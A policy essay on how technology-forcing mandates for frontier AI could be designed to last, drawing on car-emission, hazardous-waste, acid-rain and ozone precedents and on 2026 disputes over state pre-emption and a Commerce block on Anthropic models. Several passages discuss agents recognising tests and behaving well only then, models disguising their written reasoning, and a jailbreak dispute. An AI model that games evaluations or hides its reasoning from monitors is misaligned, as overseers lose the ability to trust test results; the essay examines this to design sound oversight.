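Anthropic compares giving independent researchers employee-level access to the way banking regulators station examiners inside large banks (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). The comparison is generous, because a bank cannot choose its regulator or end the inspection when it likes, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent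 researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

Krell is probably right if the job is to certify that a whole company is safe, but a small team can still find specific faults. In March 2026 METR reported that one staff member had found several new weaknesses in part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems in three weeks. Six people might be even more useful for a feasibility finding, because one working example is enough to show that a safeguard exists. They would then need to test whether it worked reliably and at what cost.

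Evaluators also need employees to speak to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

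### Industry's part in writing the rules

Firms can also influence a feasibility finding through the rules for producing the evidence. The EU leaves much of the technical detail of its AI Act to a code of practice and to standards bodies, and companies help draft both the code and the standards. Their engineers know which tests are practical, so excluding them would probably produce worse rules. But a company that helps write a test can steer it towards what its product already does well.

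Vague rules give developers some of the same influence. Under the EU's code, developers should give outside evaluators appropriate access, but the code does not define what that means in practice. A developer could offer a few days with a finished model, while an evaluator might want earlier versions, information about training and permission to switch off safeguards.

Under a technology-forcing mandate, officials should at least make the final choice of test and publish their reasons. Otherwise developers could weaken the standard without changing the number in the statute. For example, a cap of 1 breach in 10,000 runs is easy to meet if the test tasks rarely give an agent a reason to leave its scope.

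### Licensed verifiers

A government that lacks its own experts could license independent verifiers, private organisations authorised to check developers against public rules. The Illinois audits partly follow this model, but the developer hires the auditor. A stronger scheme would give verifiers a legal right of access and let the regulator withdraw a verifier's licence for careless work.

Anthropic's conditions for evaluators would be a reasonable starting point for a licence. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, economic and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. They must be expert enough to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model is pretending to be well behaved.

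It is hard for evaluators to be independent when the developer pays them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund evaluation work by Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies have given it free access to models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but few organisations could expect donations on that scale.

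If developers could choose among licensed verifiers, they would have reason to prefer lenient ones. The regulator could prevent this by charging every developer a levy, using the money to pay verifiers and assigning one to each company. Developers might then object to opening their systems to an organisation they did not trust. This concern is fair because verifiers can become targets for spies and thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, although it believed they had obtained no sensitive information.

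Licensing would also not create more experts. If only a handful of groups can assess the most advanced models, the regulator will hesitate to withdraw a licence from any of them, much as EPA hesitated to keep a large carmaker off the market. The regulator would therefore still need some technical staff of its own and the power to demand documents. The Commission has that power under the AI Act, and California's attorney general has already subpoenaed OpenAI. But officials have to know enough to request the right test results, and the judges faulted EPA for not requesting them.

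The greatest advantage of licensed verifiers might be that one organisation could work inside several developers. A verifier that had seen one company run a safeguard that another called impossible would know more about feasibility than either company's filings would reveal. But contracts that let each company control the release of its confidential evidence could keep that knowledge from the regulator. A mandate should therefore require verifiers to report such evidence to the regulator in confidence, even when they cannot publish it.

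## Designs and alliances that make a mandate last

Even a well-informed regulator can miss its own deadlines, and a legislature can repeal a penalty that works. To guard against this, lawmakers have written rules that take effect without any official's decision. They have also given some companies a commercial reason to defend a standard.

### Hammers for a late agency

In 1976 Congress gave EPA 18 months to write rules for hazardous waste. Hill (1991) recounts in *An Overview of RCRA* that EPA missed the deadline and a citizens' suit forced it to act. EPA issued the rules in stages between February 1980 and July 1982, from nearly two years to more than four years late. The Reagan administration then delayed further rules, and in 1984 Congress responded with a law containing many hammer provisions, which take effect automatically if the agency misses a deadline.

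The most important hammers concerned waste that companies put in the ground. For each kind of waste, EPA had to decide by a set date how companies must treat it before disposal. If EPA missed the date, the law would automatically ban or restrict disposal of that waste.

| Waste | Deadline in the law | EPA published its rule |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 8, 1986 | November 7, 1986 |
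| A list of wastes that California already restricted | July 8, 1987 | July 8, 1987 |
| First third of the remaining wastes | August 8, 1988 | August 17, 1988 |
| Second third | June 8, 1989 | June 23, 1989 |
| Last third | May 8, 1990 | June 1, 1990 |

This was unusually punctual for an agency that had recently been four years late. EPA's record on wastes it classed as hazardous after 1984 suggests that the hammers made the difference. EPA had six months to set a standard for each of these wastes, but no ban would follow if it was late. According to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*, it missed those deadlines and the Environmental Defense Fund sued. EPA then agreed to a schedule and issued the last of the resulting rules in 1998.

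The bans took effect less promptly than the rules. EPA could postpone a ban for up to two years if the country lacked treatment capacity, and it did so for some solvents. The first two thirds also had only a "soft hammer". If EPA set no standard for a waste, companies could keep burying it in better-built landfills, provided they certified that they had no practical alternative.

The haste may also have caused problems. A court ruled that some of the 1990 standards left hazardous ingredients untreated, and EPA had to reconsider those standards. Congress partly reversed that ruling in 1996.

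The hammers got EPA to meet its deadlines, but they are weaker evidence that mandates can force invention, because EPA based its treatment standards on technology that companies could already buy. Their main effect was on companies' incentives. A company that would otherwise gain from delay wants the agency to finish its rule if the alternative is an automatic ban. But the government must be willing to apply the ban. Congress would probably lift one that took every AI agent off the market because an agency was a month late.

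OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, reproduced with a commentary in Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), proposed the reverse of a hammer. CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but if it ran out of time, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the rule would constrain developers least when the agency was most overloaded. OpenAI's default protects developers from an agency that a hostile government has left understaffed, but it also gives them a reason to answer the agency's questions slowly. Khan suggests giving the evaluator a limited extension instead, which would keep some pressure on both the agency and developers.

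### Penalties that fall due by themselves

Most penalties require an official to bring a case against a company, and the official may decide not to. Congress removed most of that discretion from the acid rain programme it created in 1990. A power plant needed one allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emitted. Instruments in its chimneys measured emissions continuously, and if they broke down, the plant had to assume high emissions for the missing hours. For each excess ton, the plant owed $2,000, without any demand from EPA, and had to surrender an allowance from the following year.

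Allowances mostly traded for less than $200 in the 1990s, so breaking the rule cost about ten times as much as obeying it. Almost every plant complied, and emissions from the power plants in the programme fell by about a third between 1990 and 2005. The penalty also rose with inflation, unlike the fuel-economy fine.

But the programme was not a technology-forcing mandate, because plants could install existing scrubbers or burn low-sulphur coal, which was becoming cheaper to transport. The government therefore never had to try to collect automatic fines from an industry that could not comply.

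Political deadlock may protect such a penalty once Congress has enacted it. *Policy Evolution under the Clean Air Act* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2018) argues that partisan division has made the Act impossible to amend. That blocks relaxations as well as improvements. But Congress can still remove a penalty through a budget law, as it did with the fuel-economy fine in 2025.

A mandate to contain AI agents could copy the monitoring used for sulphur dioxide. A developer could record what its agents do and how often they exceed their authorised scope, with missing records counting against it. These breaches are harder to detect than sulphur dioxide because a monitor may not recognise that an agent has exceeded its permission, so examiners would still need to run their own tests.

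### Who can go to court

Citizen suits guard against agency inaction by letting private people and organisations enforce the agency's duties. They led to both the first hazardous-waste rules and the later schedule. They are slower than a hammer because a judge usually gets involved only after a deadline has passed, and may then accept a long timetable.

Limits on who can sue can also exclude some of the people with the best knowledge. The Hazardous Waste Treatment Council represented companies that treated waste and wanted strict rules. It was the petitioner in *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council*, a 1989 D.C. Circuit case about the bans on solvents and dioxins. But a year earlier, in a case about burning waste as fuel, the same court had held that the group could not sue merely because stricter rules would bring its members business. Navistar's competitors were in a better position, because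 the Clean Air Act requires nonconformance penalties to protect manufacturers that comply. A legislature that wants suppliers or complying firms to defend a standard should therefore write their interest into the law.

The state AI laws leave enforcement to the attorney general. This avoids frivolous suits, but nobody else can act if the attorney general is busy or reluctant.

### Exemptions that have to be won again

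An exemption is less likely to become permanent if it expires and the applicant must prove its case again to renew it. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, developed countries had to stop producing CFCs by 1996, except for essential uses. A use qualified only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical to society, and had no feasible substitute. A government had to apply for a specified quantity. A technical panel then reviewed the application, and the treaty's members decided together.

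The main essential use was asthma inhalers. As manufacturers developed inhalers with other propellants, the exemptions shrank. The American exemption fell from 385 tonnes for 2008 to 92 tonnes for 2010. Patients paid part of the cost, because patented inhalers replaced cheap generic ones in the United States.

A looser test for exemptions gave the phase-out of methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, a worse start. Governments could obtain "critical use" exemptions if losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market. In 2005, when developed countries were supposed to stop using it, the United States obtained exemptions equal to about 37 per cent of its 1991 consumption, up from the previous year's limit of 30 per cent. Annual renewal still reduced the exemptions to about 1 per cent by 2016.

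The treaty's exemptions differed from the American presidential ones because the countries that decided whether an American factory needed CFCs had no particular reason to please its owners. A national AI regulator could not easily reproduce that arrangement, but it could have an independent panel publish advice on each exemption before anyone granted it.

### Companies that want the standard to survive

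Suppliers of clean technology can counter the regulated industry's lobbying, because a delay costs them sales. In 1976 the makers of catalysts and other emission controls formed a trade association, MECA, which still supports the car rules. MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* calls the programme "a resounding success", a favourable view to be expected because its members sell the equipment. Suppliers' support is limited, however, because they depend on the carmakers for orders, and warnings from two suppliers helped to bring about the 1973 suspension.

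Frontier developers have fewer natural opponents of this kind. Outside companies sell tools for monitoring and isolating AI agents, and a strict cap would increase demand for those tools. But developers can build much of their containment themselves, and an outside company cannot show that its tool works on an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. A mandate could help by requiring developers to test outside tools.

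Companies that already comply also support mandates, though usually modest ones. CSIS found that state AI bills resembling industry practice became law while the most burdensome ones failed. OpenAI proposed in its blueprint that Congress adopt the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws. A company has good reason to defend rules that it already meets and its rivals may not. This support can protect a law from repeal, but it doesn't raise the standard above what the leading companies have achieved.

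### California's electric cars

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board ordered the seven largest carmakers to sell cars with no exhaust emissions, which in practice meant battery cars. It then repeatedly relaxed the order.

| Year of decision | What carmakers had to do |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Sell 2 per cent zero-emission cars in 1998, 5 per cent in 2001 and 10 per cent in 2003 |
| 1996 | Nothing before 2003, apart from building up to 3,750 demonstration cars |
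| 1998 | Meet the 10 per cent, but with very clean petrol cars for up to 6 points of it |
| 2001 | Meet only 2 of the 10 points with true zero-emission cars, if they also sold enough hybrids |
| 2003 | Start in 2005, with the option of building 250 fuel-cell cars between them by 2008 |
| 2008 | Build 7,500 fuel-cell or battery cars in 2012–14 instead of 25,000 |
| 2012 | Earn enough credits by 2025 to represent about 15 per cent of sales |
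| 2022 | Reach 35 per cent in 2026 and 100 per cent in 2035, partly with plug-in hybrids |

The first relaxation was hard to avoid, because an expert panel advised the board in 1995 that advanced batteries would not be ready for 1998. General Motors built just over 1,100 of its electric EV1, leased them to drivers and later destroyed most of them. The relaxations also created a legal weakness. In 2002 a federal judge suspended the rule after carmakers argued that its credits for hybrids amounted to regulating fuel economy, which federal law reserves for the national government.

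The technology arrived late. Battery cars reached a tenth of California's new-car sales around 2021 or 2022, about 18 years after the deadline set in 1990. By 2024, zero-emission cars and plug-in hybrids together made up about a quarter of sales.

The mandate deserves some of the credit. A company that sold more zero-emission cars than it had to could sell its surplus credits to rivals. Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, about $11 million, in early 2013, a quarter in which it sold about $68 million of these credits. But makers of laptops and phones had done much to develop the batteries, and governments in several countries subsidised electric cars heavily. California probably kept a market open for a technology that others largely developed. It could do this because each relaxation of the mandate left some requirement in place and the board in charge.

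### A permission that Congress could withdraw

California can set its own emission rules for new cars only if EPA grants a waiver (here, permission to depart from federal law rather than relief for a company), but other states may then copy them. Eleven other states adopted the 2022 version. This wider adoption has protected the rules more than a single state could. When the federal government relaxes its standards, California can keep a market for cleaner cars, and carmakers rarely want to design cars only for the weakest rule.

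The arrangement also gives opponents a single target. The first Trump administration withdrew an earlier waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. EPA approved the latest rule in December 2024. Congress used the Congressional Review Act to revoke that approval the following spring, although the Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had both advised that a waiver was not a "rule" under the Act. The Act lets a simple majority cancel a recent agency rule and forbids the agency to issue a similar one without a new law.

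President Trump signed the revocation on June 12, 2025, and California and ten other states sued the same day. Eight days later, in a separate case about an older California waiver, the Supreme Court held that fuel producers had standing to challenge that waiver. Companies that lose business to a new technology can therefore go to court, as can companies that gain from it.

To prepare for political trouble, California made an agreement with the largest truck makers in 2023. They would follow its rules even if the state lost its legal authority, in return for some flexibility. After the revocation, four of them sued to escape the agreement, and a federal judge temporarily blocked California from enforcing it, so the agreement did not give the rules the independent protection the state had hoped for.

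A commercial ally's support for a strict standard can also change with its sales forecasts. General Motors endorsed a fully electric future, then lobbied for the revocation a few years later.

### Pre-emption of state AI laws

As with California's car rules, other states have copied its AI law, and the federal government may displace it. Most attempts at pre-emption have failed or stalled, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) report.

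| Date | Attempt | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to sue states and withholding some broadband money | Existing state laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down |
| March 2026 | White House request that Congress pre-empt burdensome laws | No statute |
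| June 2026 | Obernolte-Trahan draft, with a three-year freeze | Its authors split it into 11 bills |
| July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules | Open to dispute, since critics say the agency lacks the power |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Under revision |

Opposition to pre-emption crosses party lines. The Associated Press's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) notes that Republican-led Texas and Utah have their own AI laws, and that a Republican senator, Marsha Blackburn, helped defeat the 2025 pre-emption attempt.

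Federal pressure has nevertheless weakened state law without any federal statute. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill on frontier developers passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate. The White House had written to the Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

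The Obernolte-Trahan draft, formally the Great American AI Act, would have limited states' power to regulate AI in exchange for federal duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that states could still have regulated how people use AI but not how companies build it. Large developers would have needed an independent audit every six months and faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years, along with the freeze on state regulation of AI development, unless Congress renewed them.

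A three-year life would suit a technology-forcing mandate badly, because developers facing a deadline in the fourth year could reasonably wait to see whether the law still existed. The freeze would also have stopped states from acting in the meantime. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, as saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

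The draft would have affected technical standards as well as paperwork. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to displace parts of California's law on marking AI output.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put the safety duties into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to BillTrack50, licensed verifiers would check whether the largest developers' frameworks adequately reduced catastrophic risk, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent one. The bill would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. A state cap on how often agents leave their authorised scope does not clearly fall into any of these categories, so it might survive. But developers would probably argue that the testing needed to enforce the cap was a form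 of auditing.

On November 19, Trahan proposed making the federal law a floor, which would displace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats will control both houses from January, but their 56 senators fall short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and the president could veto the bill.

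A numerical standard would make a floor easier to apply, because a limit of 1 breach in 20,000 runs is clearly stricter than 1 in 10,000, while two long safety frameworks are hard to rank. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, wants a consistent national standard because conflicting state rules are hard for companies to follow, particularly small ones. Requiring every state to use the same federal test would partly address this concern, since developers could run the test once and compare the result with each state's limit.

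The timing of federal preemption matters as much as its scope. OpenAI's blueprint would let Congress displace state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. Khan warns that Congress might displace them before CAISI had working evaluation methods, leaving neither regime in operation. ARI argues that a weak federal law should not displace any state law. Keeping state law in force until the federal regulator had begun testing would be a stronger safeguard, because it would give developers who wanted a single national rule a reason to help the regulator start.

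State AI laws have no federal waiver like the one behind California's car rules. This may be an advantage, because Congress could cancel that waiver by simple majority. Congress would normally need 60 Senate votes to pass a new law that directly displaced SB 53. Budget laws can avoid that threshold, but the Senate rejected a 2025 attempt to displace state AI laws through a budget bill.

### Would rewards last longer than rules?

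In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) argues that governments should reward safety while there is little political support for mandates. He proposes tax credits for safety research, a tax reduction for customers who buy certified systems, preference in government purchasing, and prizes. These incentives impose no compliance costs, so developers have less reason to fight them. They may also produce the tests and safeguards that a later mandate would need. Arbel presents them as a complement to regulation and acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make today's models safe.

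His case is strong on getting a policy started, but the history of electric cars gives much weaker support to the idea that rewards also last longer than mandates. Congress revoked the waiver for California's mandate in June 2025. Within a month it ended the reward, a federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers of electric cars. The July budget law that ended the credit also cut the fuel-economy fine to zero.

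Other credits have had mixed records. Congress repeatedly let the tax credit for wind power lapse, and after each of three lapses around 2000, new construction fell by more than 70 per cent. The credit for research on rare diseases, which Arbel uses as his model, has survived since 1983, but Congress halved its rate in 2017. A credit competes with other uses of public money, and it costs more as more people use it. Arbel's example of a 10 per cent credit for customers could cost the Treasury $4.7 billion a year on one developer's sales of $47 billion.

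Government purchasing can change even faster because it needs no new law. Arbel cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War as evidence that federal contracts matter even to leading developers. The dispute was over limits Anthropic had placed on military use of its models, so it also shows that a government can use its purchasing power against a company's safety conditions.

Some of Arbel's evidence for prestige is weak. He notes that workplaces in a federal safety recognition scheme have injury rates about half their industry's average. But a workplace needs a good safety record to join, so the figure is poor evidence of what the scheme achieves.

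Rewards also fail to put pressure on the company that most needs it, because a developer that prefers to sell an uncontained agent can forgo the credit. Arbel's main example is Volvo, which made three-point seat belts standard in 1959 and let competitors copy them. Nine years later the federal government still saw a need to require belts in all new cars.

The most durable reward in these cases may be one that other companies pay for. Carmakers that missed California's quota bought credits from Tesla, so the reward did not depend on the state's budget. The credits lose value if the mandate ends, but while it lasts, they give at least one company a large financial reason to defend it.

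### An illustrative clause

The clause below would be part of a federal law limiting how often AI agents leave their authorised scope. Its dates and numbers are invented. It assumes that existing technology can meet the ceiling of 1 breach in 1,000 runs but not yet the limit of 1 in 10,000.

1. **Limit.** From January 1, 2030, a frontier developer may not sell an AI agent that leaves its authorised scope in more than 1 of every 10,000 runs, except as paragraphs 4 and 6 allow.
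2. **Test.** The regulator must publish an official test by January 1, 2028, after independent experts have reviewed it in public. If the regulator is late, the date in paragraph 1 moves by the same number of days. Until the test appears, no developer may release a new agent unless a person approves each action the agent takes outside the customer's own systems.
3. **Records.** Developers must record what their agents do and report every known breach. The regulator uses the official test or the records from ordinary use, whichever gives the higher rate, and counts a run with missing records as a breach.
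4. **Fee.** A developer may sell an agent that misses the limit but stays within 1 breach in 1,000 runs if it pays a fee. The fee rises evenly from nothing at the limit to 5 per cent of the agent's revenue at the ceiling, and these rates increase by half each year. It falls due every quarter without a demand. The regulator pays the money to developers that meet the limit, or holds it for the first one that does.
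5. **Ceiling.** A developer must withdraw any agent that exceeds 1 breach in 1,000 runs. It may offer customers an earlier version that stays within the ceiling.
6. **Exemptions.** The regulator may exempt a named use for one year if an independent panel finds that the use is essential to health or safety and that no complying agent can do the work. The developer must apply again each year, and the regulator may not renew the exemption for a larger volume of use.
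7. **Lawsuits.** A developer that meets the limit, a company that sells containment tools, or a person whose systems an agent has entered may sue to enforce this law.
8. **States.** A state may set a stricter limit if it uses the official test. This law displaces no state law until the regulator has published that test and begun to apply it.

A government could tolerate enforcing the rule in paragraph 2, because existing agents would stay on sale and new ones would be slower but still usable. The slowdown would give developers a reason to help the regulator finish the test, even though a late test would also give them more time to meet the limit.

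Under paragraph 4, a developer at the ceiling with $47 billion of agent sales would owe a fee of $2.35 billion in the first year and about $3.5 billion in the second. Both amounts exceed the $2 billion that compliance cost in the invented example of three developers. Paying the money to complying developers would protect a leader from the loss that Ford risked in 1973. It might also make the fee a less convenient target for a budget law, because the government would keep none of the revenue.

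A later Congress could repeal any clause, but this one is meant to ensure that by then at least one developer is earning money from the rule. It would fail if every developer stayed above the limit, because the fees would accumulate unclaimed and the whole industry would want them back.

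## What differs when the regulated technology is frontier AI

The illustrative clause gives a regulator until 2028 to publish a test of whether AI agents stay within their authorised scope. In 1970 Congress could order a 90 per cent cut in car emissions without first waiting for a test, because engineers could already measure exhaust in grams per mile. The carmakers and EPA argued about catalysts, wear and fuel, but they agreed on what they were measuring.

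### A mandate needs a test before it needs a safeguard

Alignment, or whether an AI system does what its developers and users intend, has no unit of measurement and no agreed test. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) calls a proposed rule technically feasible if "consensus technical and engineering solutions" exist for implementing it. A technology-forcing mandate deliberately fails this criterion, because it requires technology that has not yet been developed. But legislators can more easily wait a few years for a safeguard than for a test of whether it works. Without a way to measure the result, engineers have no defined target, and a regulator cannot tell a developer that has nearly complied from one that has done nothing.

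Guha and colleagues also point out that a goal such as fairness has several technical definitions, which can conflict. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a brief on the same research, raises a similar problem with "dangerous capabilities". If a law simply required models to be aligned, each developer could choose a definition that its model already satisfied, and a court would have little basis for preferring another.

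Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, might one day provide a measuring tool comparable to an exhaust analyser. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in 2025 that the research was too immature to mandate. Such a rule would have bound his company, but he was probably right that a law could not usefully prescribe the method. The 1970 Act avoided a similar difficulty by requiring clean exhaust without specifying the catalyst. An AI law could likewise specify how an agent must behave, but examiners would then have to judge the agent mainly by its behaviour in tests.

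That evidence is less reliable than an exhaust reading, because an agent may work out that someone is testing it. METR, which investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, thought OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to understand how their evaluation would score them. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to cheat, whereas an agent might learn to cheat without anyone intending it.

Examiners can look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes out as it works, provided the model can't disguise that reasoning. OpenAI treats a model's inability to control its written reasoning as a sign of safety. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the measured rate of control, in reasoning 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long, rose from 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 1.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate is still low enough for the reasoning to be useful evidence, but it more than tripled from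 one model to the next, and a regulator designing a test for 2030 could not assume it would stay low.

Of the three example mandates, reliable marking of AI output is the easiest to measure now. Examiners would know which items came from a model and which from a person, so they could count a detector's errors however badly it performed. Guha and colleagues describe a dispute over whether developers can mark their models' output reliably, particularly text, but examiners could measure compliance whichever side is right. Marking is therefore in much the same position as car exhaust was in 1970.

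Examiners can also count how often an agent leaves its scope, but the count is less reliable if the agent recognises the test. Suppose an agent leaves its scope in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary runs. If it recognises nine in ten tests and stays within scope in those, it will appear to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. The security of model weights is the hardest of the three to measure. A government team may fail to steal the weights because the developer's defences are good or because the team lacks skill.

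These mandates, except for marking, are less likely to hold than the car standards were. A developer that wants an extension can always point to doubts about the test, and the regulator may not know enough to disagree.

### What a delay costs when the product keeps changing

The judges in the 1973 car case could treat a year's delay as minor because it would have little effect on total emissions. The cars sold that year were also much like those sold the year before. A year's delay to an AI mandate could allow the release of models considerably more capable than the ones legislators had in mind.

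METR measures this progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that time horizons double roughly every four months. At that rate, the EU's 16-month postponement of its rules on high-risk uses spans four doublings. If the best model had a one-hour time horizon on the original date, the best model on the new date would have a 16-hour one.

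This result depends heavily on the doubling time, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put at 89 days for the period since 2024 and about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The table shows how many times longer the tasks would become during three delays from the older cases.

| Delay | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (first suspension for cars) | 17 | 8 | 3 |
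| 16 months (EU high-risk uses) | 44 | 16 | 5 |
| 36 months (train control) | About 5,000 | 512 | 35 |

The bottom row is not a forecast. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best model it evaluated in spring 2026 had already reached that length. A model that succeeds half the time is also far too unreliable for most work. Most importantly, the horizon measures ability and is a poor guide to danger. An agent that can do a 16-hour task will not necessarily act outside its assigned scope 16 times as often as one limited to one-hour tasks, though it may do more damage before anyone notices.

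Even one or two doublings would weaken the judges' argument as applied to AI. But delay is less harmful than it was for cars in one respect, because a developer can replace a model on its own servers overnight, whereas a car sold during a suspension stayed on the road for years. A late safeguard could therefore reach almost every user at once, except those running downloaded weights, but it could not undo an attack or theft that had already happened.

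Rapid progress gives governments a better reason to refuse an extension, but it also gives developers a better reason to reopen the rules. Congress could bring the 1975 hydrocarbon limit into force five years late without rewriting it, because a limit set in grams still meant the same thing. A test of AI agents published in 2028 might be far too easy by 2030, or fail to cover the work agents were doing by then. The regulator would have to revise it repeatedly, and developers could press for an easier version each time, so in practice the deadline may survive more easily than the test. A statute could require every new test to be at least as demanding as the last, but the regulator would need considerable expertise to judge whether it was.

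### The models that Washington held back in June 2026

A major weakness of EPA in the 1970s was that few people believed it would keep popular products off the market. In June 2026, however, the Trump administration kept two Anthropic models off the market, ten days after the president signed an order rejecting compulsory licensing.

In that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House created the voluntary scheme for government access before release and promised not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the relevant section authorised "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

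Fear of losing ground to foreign competitors weakened even the voluntary scheme. The president withdrew an earlier version amid concerns about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft gave the government up to 90 days' access to a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed 30.

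On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5, which it had released days earlier, or Claude Mythos 5, the more powerful model on which Fable was built. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, a trusted partner had found one that could help make a cyber weapon work, and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026) contrasts this account with the company's in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed only a few minor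 flaws, which were already known and could be found by other public models.

Anthropic also suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If Anthropic was right, the government had briefly imposed a requirement that no available technology could meet. But the government had published no test and set no deadline. According to Sacks, Anthropic only had to repair one fault.

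### A doubtful legal basis and a quiet ending

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company needs an export licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without public comment. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by parties from certain countries, including Russia and China, although its letter covered all foreign nationals. Commerce also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

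Neither provision settles whether using a model over the internet is an export. Users receive answers but not the model's weights or source code, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. But he noted that the House of Representatives had felt it necessary to pass a bill in January extending export controls to remote access. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the Anthropic order, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

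The government began to ease its controls on June 26, when it allowed selected companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for those users (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). On June 30 he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither side described the technical changes behind the decision, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic met the government's standard or the government relaxed it.

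OpenAI received a request rather than an order. On June 26 it limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved organisations, but it argued in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Sam Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

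The voluntary scheme now has an unwritten penalty. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies knew it had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June order. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter, and said that no such review was required. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met the leading developers in August to clear up confusion about the rules, but kept the rulebook private.

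### Whether national security would help a mandate

The June restrictions showed that the government was willing to block a leading company's models, which makes a threat to enforce a mandate more believable. But it lifted the restrictions after only 18 days, and by then critics were complaining that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up.

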